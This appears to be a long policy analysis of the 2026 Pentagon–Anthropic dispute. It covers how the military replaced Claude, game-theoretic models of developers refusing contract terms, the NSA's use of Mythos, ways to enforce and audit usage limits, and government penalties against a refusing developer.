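People who knew the Pentagon's systems expected replacing Claude to be slow. In mid-February 2026, an official who was criticising Anthropic admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, and said rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. The day before the ban, sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* estimated that the military would need at least three months to get another tool as powerful onto its classified networks, and that fully replacing Claude could take twelve months or longer.

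The orders allowed less time than that, since the Pentagon's 180-day phase-out ended on September 1. Testing of rival models began three days after Hegseth announced the designation. But on March 17 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks.

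Officials' later accounts of their progress don't agree. In August they told the New York Times that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude Gov now ran other models (article also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, put the figure at "about 90%" and expected to finish by the end of the month. The August figure may have included systems that had a new model but still had some users on the old one. According to the BBC's sources, Claude was last used at the beginning of October, seven months after the ban.

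The accounts of Palantir's Maven platform conflict more seriously. The officials quoted in August said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven altogether, and Michael said in September that Palantir's work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use there around the end of September.

Michael had a reason to report an early finish, because the government was telling two courts that Claude was a security risk while its own forces relied on it in a war. The BBC's sources may have seen only part of the system. Both accounts could be right if Palantir changed the platform's main model by the summer and some commands kept using older tools they had built around Claude. The BBC's date is the better measure of how long a complete switch takes, because a switch isn't complete while the system still needs the old model.

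Contractors moved at different speeds. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Larger companies got contradictory orders from the Air Force, which told its contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" because the outcome of the lawsuits might change the instructions again.

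The Pentagon therefore took more than twice as long as the shortest estimate, but much less time than the longest. It had advantages that many governments lack, including a large budget, orders from the president and several American developers eager for the work. However, it also had an unusually large number of systems to change.

### Where the time went

Installing a different model is the easy part of switching, provided that the new model has clearance and the network has chips able to run it. A source close to Palantir called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and the magazine estimated that it would take minutes. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had reached the classified networks first largely because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the biggest share of the Pentagon's joint cloud service.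 Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI had worked mainly with Microsoft's.

Next, engineers have to rework the inputs and the connected software. In March, Reuters reported that Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. That is more rework than one would expect from Lauren Kahn's description of Claude. Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said it sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent.

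Suppose the first step of a workflow prompts the model to list every place named in a report, and the second step looks up each place on a map. Claude puts one name on each line, which is the format the software needs. A new model adds a short introduction above the list, and the software looks that up as a place too. An engineer can fix the prompt in minutes, but somebody has to notice the error first and check afterwards that the new prompt hasn't caused a different one. If a command has 400 workflows and each takes an engineer a day, five engineers will need sixteen working weeks.

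Retesting overlaps with this work. The Pentagon asked 25 people who already relied heavily on its AI tools to try models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The testers came from five military commands around the world and worked on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and each performed best with prompts adapted to it. Giving every model Claude's old prompts would therefore have made the rivals look worse than they were.

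At the start, people worried most about security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

Finally, users have to learn how the new model behaves. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which prompts work badly and which answers to double-check, and the people who have built the most on Claude would have the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), feared that it would be slightly worse early in the switch, because users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

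The Pentagon has not published how long each part of the switch took, but the dates give some indication. Approval went much faster than Saunders had feared. By mid-August, less than six months after the ban, rivals' models were running in most of the systems that had used Claude. The last systems took until October even though approved replacements already existed, so reworking the connected software and moving its users probably took longest. A defence secretary can order officials to approve a model sooner, but hundreds of old prompts would still have to be adapted to it.

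Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline. This was reasonable for someone who expected the ban to end, because an office that switched immediately might have had to pay to switch away and then back. A developer in a dispute therefore benefits if its customer's staff expect the dispute to be short.

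### What users thought of the replacements

In March many users thought the replacements for Claude were worse. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor also said that the Pentagon's career technology staff hated the decision to stop using Claude, because they had finally got operators comfortable using AI. Some people who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to searching them by hand in Excel.

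By September Michael was telling reporters that the change had "been great". According to Vincent, he said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. The official who described the power users' tests in May had also reported less resistance than the Pentagon expected, although some testers had preferred Claude at first. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact.

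Michael and Sankar were both defending their own work. Michael had led the break with Anthropic. Sankar is the technology chief of Palantir, which has Maven-related contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion, so he was unlikely to say on television that the platform had got worse. The Pentagon official would not share the scores or rankings from the tests. The people who complained in March were also biased, because they had just lost a tool they liked, and they had spent little time with the alternatives.

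The two groups were also judging different models. ChatGPT and Grok improved between March and September, while the Pentagon probably took no new versions of Claude after the ban. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would have gained about 7 points in those six months. Users who preferred the latest ChatGPT in September may have been comparing a new model with an old one. They might have liked a new Claude even more, but the ban kept them from getting one.

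### Building systems so that models can be replaced

Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whether or not it had quarrelled with the model's developer. If that model had been Gemini or another one that then fell behind, he said, soldiers would have been stuck with worse AI. His first aim was to have several models, because the leading model changes every month or even every week.

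Engineers can design software from the start to make switching developers easier. The platform's programs send their requests to a small intermediary program, which adds the prompts written for the model in use, converts the request into the right format and returns the answer in a standard form. Engineers also keep a set of test tasks with good answers. When they change models, they rewrite the prompts and rerun the tests, but they don't have to change the databases or the users' screens.

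The switching cost of 10 in the earlier example might break down as follows. The second column assumes the agency has designed its software in this way and has already had a second developer's model approved. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the switch | Built around one model | Built to change models |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the new model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reworking inputs and connected software | 4 | 1.5 |
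| Retesting | 1.5 | 1 |
| Security approval | 2 | 0 |
| Retraining users | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

The rival's model was worth 97 before switching costs, so after them it is now worth 93 instead of 87. The original developer's leverage falls from 13 to 7. If the two sides split the gain equally, the price of the new version falls from 6.5 to 3.5. The agency saves 3 without switching, so this design is worth having if it costs less than 3 to build and maintain.

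Some companies can already switch between models. According to Stan, Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose their own models, and that the ability to switch has been driving Palantir's commercial growth. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from Anthropic's removal because no part of its work depends on a single language model.

Competition among developers also seems to have brought new versions in faster. A Pentagon official said in August that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, well within Hegseth's 30-day limit. The official didn't say on which network, and four days would be much less impressive on an unclassified one.

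A customer that can change models easily may find it harder to change platforms. The prompts, tests and connections are part of a system that Palantir supplies, so the customer would have to rebuild them if it left. By making Anthropic's model replaceable, Palantir may therefore gain some of the leverage that Anthropic loses.

A government that spreads its purchases over seven companies also gives each of them less reason to build something for it. Claude Gov, for example, required extra training that commercial customers didn't need. A developer that expects to lose the work whenever a rival scores slightly higher might offer only its ordinary model with a few refusals removed. The government could avoid this by paying for special training separately, but it would then be paying several developers to do the same thing.

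### What happens if all the developers object?

Having several suppliers doesn't help a government much if they all reject the same term. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The term hardly mattered for unclassified work such as making slides, but it raised hard ethical questions in classified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Some executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. They may also have feared a revolt by their own engineers, like the 2018 staff revolt that led Google to leave Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage.

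Game theory helps explain why developers with similar objections might act differently. Suppose two developers have equally good models and the government's contract is worth 8. If both refuse the term, the government gives in, and each developer gets half the contract plus 2, the value that developer places on keeping its limits. If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract. If both accept, they share the contract and neither keeps its limits. Each cell of the table lists the first developer's result first.

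| | Second developer refuses | Second developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First developer refuses | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| First developer accepts | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting, whatever the other does. If the other refuses, accepting yields 8 instead of 6, and if the other accepts, it yields 4 instead of 0. Both therefore accept and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had refused.

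A developer can also lose something by accepting, such as staff or customers. If that loss is 3, a developer that accepts alone gets 5, which is less than the 6 it would get if both refused. But if the other developer accepts, it does better to accept too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. With these numbers, each developer will refuse if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse. If the loss is 5, a developer does better to refuse whatever the other does, and Anthropic acted as though it were in that position.

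The more developers there are, the less confident any one of them can be that all its rivals will also refuse. If each rival is 80 per cent likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that they all refuse is about 51 per cent with three rivals and 26 per cent with six. The Pentagon's agreements with seven companies in May therefore gave it protection against a joint refusal as well as a choice of models.

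The government might also not yield. If accepting lowers a developer's payoff by 3 and the developer is sure that its only rival will refuse, accepting is worth 5 and refusing is worth 6 multiplied by the chance that the government yields. Refusing is therefore better only if the developer puts that chance above five in six. In late February the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic with a ban, and nobody could have thought it was that likely to yield.

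### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the announcement that banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI knew by then that Anthropic had refused, but Grok had received its authorisation a few days earlier, so the Pentagon would still have had another model if OpenAI had refused too. OpenAI therefore had little prospect of the good result that comes in the game when every developer refuses.

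OpenAI apparently underestimated the backlash to accepting the Pentagon's terms. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reports that users and staff reacted badly and that at least one employee quit over the decision. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then after the backlash hastily added surveillance guardrails like those Anthropic had asked for. Sam Altman argued that the agreement kept both of Anthropic's limits.

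If Altman was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. One possible reason is that OpenAI's limits were weaker. For example, a clause that forbids only surveillance that is already illegal does not further restrict a customer entitled to "all lawful uses". Another possible reason is that the Pentagon cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them. Michael's objection to Anthropic was that he could not predict what the company or its model would do during an operation. OpenAI may also have been in a stronger position after signing than before, because the Pentagon had just lost Claude and would have had difficulty managing a second public break within a month.

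In practice, a company can accept first and ask for changes later, when its customer has fewer alternatives. The game can't show this because it lets each developer answer only yes or no, and only once. But OpenAI's leverage would soon have weakened, because by May the Pentagon had agreements with six other companies.

### Why developers can't simply agree to refuse

In the United States, it could be illegal for developers to escape the prisoner's dilemma by promising each other that they will refuse. Antitrust law lets a company decide on its own whom to supply and on what terms, but restricts agreements between competitors not to deal with a customer.

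The closest precedent involved a government customer. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay, agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within weeks, which is the game's predicted outcome when everyone refuses. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, regardless of the lawyers' belief that better pay would improve their clients' defence.

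AI developers could argue that they were asking for limits on surveillance and weapons rather than money, and a court might then look more closely at the purpose and effects of their agreement. That argument carries some risk, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court said the law does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. A developer's lawyers would probably advise it not to discuss a joint refusal, particularly when the government that might prosecute is also the customer.

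Developers can still refuse separately and say so in public. If a refusal would be embarrassing to reverse, rivals have some reason to expect the company to keep to it. Anthropic made its refusal public before the deadline, but OpenAI signed anyway. Congress could do more by passing a law that sets the same limits for every supplier, since no company would then lose a contract by insisting on them. A government can get a similar result by writing the limits into a standard contract. In May 2026, the White House considered doing this with an agreement that Anthropic had negotiated.

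### Mythos, a model without a close rival

In both the game and the Pentagon's plan to use several suppliers, the developers' models are similar enough to replace one another. In April 2026, less than two months after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which other developers' models couldn't replace because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic restricted it to about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely.

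One of those organisations was the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps to protect government networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling the courts that using Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who confirmed that the NSA was using the model, one of whom said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. British intelligence said it had access through Britain's AI Security Institute. On April 17 Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss wider use in government.

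A former official told the New York Times that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised what it had barred itself from using. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the military's own defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos.

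Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Most organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month, according to The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*, but the number doesn't show how many another model would have missed. The NSA needs to exploit flaws as well as find them to get into foreign networks, so it probably had more to lose from switching models than a bank that only wanted to check its own software.

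The Pentagon expected this advantage to be short. Michael said in May that rivals would release models with similar abilities every month or two, The Star reports, and OpenAI had shown its own cybersecurity model to federal staff in April. But NSA officials were still defending their need for Mythos in August, four months after its release. If Epoch's estimate was right, ordinary progress would have brought other developers' models to the same level by about November. In October, Epoch placed the best open-weight model for this work six to seven months behind closed ones, close to the level of the leading closed models when Mythos appeared. Anthropic's monopoly therefore probably lasted longer than Michael predicted but less than a year.

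### Chips that only some models could use

A chip shortage made it even harder for the NSA to use a rival's model. The intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell chips to run the newest models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos also ran on older chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises a New York Times report, this supposedly made Mythos the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks.

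Buying the chips would not have solved the problem immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use, because they keep classified data centres physically separate and under stricter security rules. The new chips also need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, which would have needed a separate agreement.

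The White House approved a request to Congress for $9 billion to buy chips and build data centres for them, and began moving $800 million from other budgets in the meantime. The new data centres would let the agencies run almost any developer's model, so much of this money would in effect make it easier for them to switch developers. Until the data centres opened, Anthropic would have kept its advantage over OpenAI even if OpenAI's model had been just as good. Rivals could reduce that advantage by making a model that ran on less powerful hardware.

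### What Anthropic got in return

In May, Anthropic was close to completing an NSA contract that Wiles had personally approved. The contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" term over which talks with the Pentagon had collapsed. The White House wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies.

Anthropic had therefore obtained something close to its limit on mass surveillance from an agency inside the department that had banned it for insisting on that limit and another on autonomous weapons. No similar clause on autonomous weapons has been reported, though one would matter less at an agency that gathers intelligence. A clause can also outlast the advantage that helped to win it. Rivals may have caught up with Mythos by the end of the year, but the NSA would still have to follow the contract until it expired or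 both sides changed it.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic won by bargaining. The company did not have to threaten to withhold Mythos, and the NSA was already using the model before the contract was ready. Anthropic also wanted defenders to have the model and wanted a ban overturned. Some White House officials wanted the dispute to end so that agencies could use Anthropic's tools, and they might have accepted the clause for that reason alone. Still, the government refused such a term in February, when rivals were close to matching the best model Anthropic could offer, but was ready to accept one in May.

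Anthropic gained much less from the rest of the Pentagon. Michael said in May that the company's lawsuit had put negotiations on hold. Asked whether Anthropic could do anything to return to favour, he answered "not at the Department of War." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the ban in September. While the NSA was trying Mythos on foreign networks, the Pentagon still did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code, jobs for which it could buy a good enough model from another developer.

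## Can a developer use future versions to enforce limits on the current one?

A developer that has handed over a model's weights can't stop a government from using them in ways the contract forbids. But it can refuse to supply the next version if the government breaks the contract. A government that wants future versions badly enough might therefore keep to the terms.

The threat to withhold future versions works only if the developer is likely to find out when a government breaks the limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. When one of its executives reportedly asked about a military operation, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

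### When it pays to keep the terms

The economist Lester Telser described agreements of this kind in *A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements* (1980). No court or other outsider enforces them, and a wronged party can only stop dealing with the other. Each side therefore keeps its word only while it expects to gain more from future dealings than from cheating now. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players interact repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. James Friedman showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) that players who care enough about the future can cooperate even if each would gain by cheating in a single round, because each expects a breach to end the cooperation permanently.

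Suppose an agency would gain g by using its model for a forbidden purpose. The developer has a chance p of discovering this, and if it does, it never supplies the agency again. The agency then loses L, the developer's leverage from the earlier example, in every later model generation. It gives the next generation a weight d relative to the current one. If d is 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next generation matters as much as a loss of 9 now, and a loss of 10 in the generation after that as much as 8.1. Adding up the weights of all future generations gives d/(1 − d). The agency keeps to the terms if

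g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

Let L be 5, its value in the earlier example after the switching cost fell to 2. With d at 0.9, all future generations together count for nine times L, or 45. Suppose the forbidden use is worth 10. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the agency breaks the terms because its expected loss is 4.5. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 22.5 and it keeps them. The threshold is about 22 per cent. The condition is the same for an agency that would break the terms in every generation until caught, since it faces the same choice each time.

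The calculation assumes that the agency gets new versions free. If it pays 2.5 for each one, it loses only the other 2.5 when it is cut off, and the chance of discovery has to reach 44 per cent. A developer that uses its leverage to charge more therefore has less left to enforce its terms.

The officials who decide may also care less about the future than their agency should. If they expect to leave office soon and d is only 0.5, losing all future generations counts for at most L, or 5, so the agency would break the terms even if it were certain to be caught.

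The same thing happens when the relationship is about to end. During the six-month phase-out of Claude, the Pentagon officially had no future versions to lose. A threat to withhold them could have influenced only officials who expected the ban to be lifted. There is no evidence that the Pentagon broke Anthropic's terms in those months.

### What a rival does to the threat

A good rival model makes L smaller. If the rival's model in the example becomes as good as the developer's, L falls to 2 if switching still costs 2, and to 1 if switching costs only 1. The table shows the agency's expected loss from a breach, with d at 0.9. The agency keeps to the terms only if that loss is at least 10.

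| Loss per generation (L) | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | Certain discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 |

When L is 2, a 50 per cent chance of discovery is no longer enough to deter the agency from breaking the terms. When L is 1, the agency breaks them even if it is sure to be caught, because it loses so little by replacing the developer.

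A rival that accepts "all lawful uses" also gives the agency less reason to break the original developer's terms, because the agency can keep using that developer's model for permitted work and use the rival's for the forbidden job. By breaking the terms, the agency would gain only whatever advantage the original model has over the rival's at that job. The developer's limit would apply to its own model, but it would not stop the government from doing the job.

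### The question about the Venezuela raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, though Albergotti thinks it played no meaningful role. Soon afterwards, someone from Anthropic discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular meetings. The executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved, told the Pentagon.

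Other accounts differ about what Anthropic's representative said. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a senior administration official says the company asked whether the raid had involved its software and indicated that it might not approve if so. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, The Wall Street Journal's sources said an employee had asked how Palantir deployed the model.

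Anthropic told Albergotti that the account of the exchange was false, and that it had discussed the matter with partners only in routine conversations on "strictly technical matters". Hegseth brought it up when he met Dario Amodei on February 24, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concerns with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In its order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed that Amodei also confirmed to the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

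The question alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, because of what it might mean for the next operation. Fortune (2026) reports that he recalled thinking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", and he took his concern to Hegseth. He argued in a March 2 memorandum that the question had worsened Anthropic's "hostile posture", but he also wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. If he was right about the contract, Anthropic had no breach to discover and no grounds for withholding anything.

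The D.C. Circuit instead described a dispute over whether the contract barred this use of Claude. America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* likewise cites reports that Anthropic had not known about the use and believed it might have broken the terms. In the district court, Judge Lin found that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Lin concluded that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

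Someone at Anthropic probably did make an inquiry, since even the company reportedly called it routine. The claim that it implied disapproval rests on one Palantir executive's impression, which officials made public while they were in a dispute with Anthropic. Amodei's later assurance is better evidence of the company's position, although he gave it when the Pentagon was already threatening to drop Claude.

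The episode shows how hard it is for a developer to find out about a breach. Palantir was better placed than Anthropic to know how the military used Claude, but Albergotti writes that Palantir, on principle, does not control what the government does with its technology. Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. Developers now have a reason not to ask contractors how the government uses their models, and other contractors have a reason to tell them less.

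A developer that can't ask may have to act on rumours, which weakens its threat. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a real breach, but also a 10 per cent chance in each generation of wrongly cutting off an agency that has kept to the terms. Keeping to the terms then does less to protect the agency's supply, which is also less likely to last. The agency's expected loss from a breach falls from 22.5 to about 9.5, so it breaks the terms.

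### Asking for exceptions

A developer can also learn about a forbidden use when a customer asks for permission. According to Albergotti, Anthropic declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement in 2025 because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Those contractors had time to ask and to find another supplier.

In a military emergency, there may be no time to ask the developer for an exception. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an official's account of a similar exchange about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile. The official characterised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if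 the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic also denied ever asking for a role in approving operations and said it had proposed contract language disavowing any veto.

Even if Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to relax a limit in some cases. But an exception that requires a phone call is of little use when the military has only minutes to act. A contract could instead list the emergencies in which the military may act first and report to an agreed inspector afterwards.

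### Ways to make use visible

Both limits that Anthropic insisted on are hard to check. An outsider can see the damage from an autonomous strike but can't tell from it whether a person approved the target. Mass surveillance may leave no public trace. Anthropic also thought it could happen by accident, if Claude collected more information about Americans than its user intended.

A contract could allow an independent auditor with a security clearance to read a random sample of prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 breaks the terms, a sample of 3,000 has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one, just above the 22 per cent needed in the example. The auditor would also have to recognise the breach. A request to summarise one person's travel looks harmless by itself, and is evidence of mass surveillance only alongside thousands of similar requests. The auditor also couldn't tell from the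 prompts what people did with the answers.

Anthropic can't read the prompts sent to Claude Gov, but a third party could hold the model's risk scores for them and tell Anthropic only how many passed a certain level. This count would reveal no secrets, but an analyst studying foreign weapons might produce many high scores while doing permitted work. The log of scores would also have to cover every copy of the model. A contractor that hosts the weights could agree to this, but a government with its own copy could run a duplicate on a machine that keeps no log.

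Inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, can demand records and question staff, so they might uncover a misuse that a sample would miss. However, they look mainly for waste and illegality, and Anthropic wanted its clauses because they forbade some things the law allowed. The defense secretary can also block the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, though Congress must be told.

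Congressional committees can ask about whole programmes, so they are more likely to discover a policy of mass surveillance than a single misuse. But members can't pass secrets on to a supplier. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could only hint at it in public. The programme became widely known in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

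The chance of such a leak rises with the number of people who know. If 200 people take part in a forbidden programme and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of a leak is about 33 per cent. With 20 people it is about 4 per cent. A model that does the work of most analysts therefore removes most potential whistleblowers.

Anthropic's cleared engineers could notice misuse while fixing a fault, but they work on a deployed model only when the Pentagon lets them. They also can't legally tell uncleared colleagues what they saw. If they could tell a cleared executive, the executive might have to stop the next delivery without telling the rest of the company why.

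Most of these methods would inform somebody other than the developer. To decide whether to supply the next version, the developer needs to know only whether the agency has kept to the terms. A contract could let the agency receive each new version only after an agreed inspector certifies that it has, so the developer would not have to learn what the model had been used for. The arrangement would be only as reliable as the inspector, who would need access to every copy of the model and protection from dismissal by the agency.

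### Should a government answer to its supplier?

Many officials think a supplier should have no such power, however it learns of a breach. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a model that missions depend on.

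If a company may decline business, it can presumably refuse to sell another model to a customer that broke the terms of the last sale. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a company withholds the next version, the government keeps its existing copy and can buy elsewhere. That is a much weaker power than stopping a model mid-operation, which is what Michael said he feared.

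Albergotti compares Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not seek a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison fits the clause on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for them. By Albergotti's reasoning, the company should have warned the Pentagon and left the risk to it. But a pilot who ignores the warning mainly endangers themselves and the plane, while a mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill civilians, so Anthropic had more reason than the jet maker to ask for a guarantee.

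The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's main concern was that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Michael called the company's proposed limits "just not workable". Anthropic was asking the government to accept stricter limits than Congress had set, which makes the objection about elected government harder to answer.

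Some people who share Anthropic's concerns would also rather have Congress decide. On a Brookings podcast, the lawyer Stephanie Pell called a fight between a chief executive and the Pentagon "a terrible way to make public policy". The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* defends the company but calls for legislation. A law would also give inspectors general clearer grounds to investigate a breach. Until Congress passes one, such a limit may exist only in a contract.

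The concern about private power is most serious when the threat to withhold new versions is most effective. The government can ignore the supplier's conditions and buy elsewhere if L is small, but if L is large, a company can obtain limits that no legislature has approved. Anthropic was closest to that position in the spring of 2026, when the NSA wanted Mythos and had no good substitute. Yet the White House had approved the NSA contract and its reported limit on surveillance. The government could have refused the clause and gone without Mythos, and its own officials were able to judge what it would lose by doing so.

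## What can a government do to a developer that refuses?

A developer's home government can take its business elsewhere, as any customer can, but it can also penalise the company for refusing or try to order it to supply the model. In 2026 the US government cancelled Anthropic's Pentagon contracts, excluded the company from other firms' defence work and threatened to compel it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. In a separate episode, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

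### Cancelling contracts

Both Anthropic and Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. When the Pentagon cancelled, Anthropic lost an agreement worth at most $200 million and the Pentagon lost future versions of Claude. A government that cancels therefore suffers the same loss that the developer could threaten to impose by withholding new versions.

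In June President Trump sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the heads of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments. It directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A developer that keeps refusing one agency's terms could therefore lose its work for the others. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy from diverse suppliers and to adapt or build their own AI where commercial products fall short, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If they do, cancelling a developer's contract will disrupt their work less.

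### Excluding a developer from other companies' work

Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further than cancellation. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell to the military and also rent Anthropic the computers it uses to train and run its models. Taken literally, the order would have barred them from doing both.

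The government's lawyers later interpreted the designation much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on Pentagon work. Contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

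Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That was its own estimate, made while seeking emergency relief, but it shows why exclusion is a stronger threat than cancellation. A company that can easily do without one government contract may be unable to ignore the loss of other customers who leave because they aren't sure what the ban covers.

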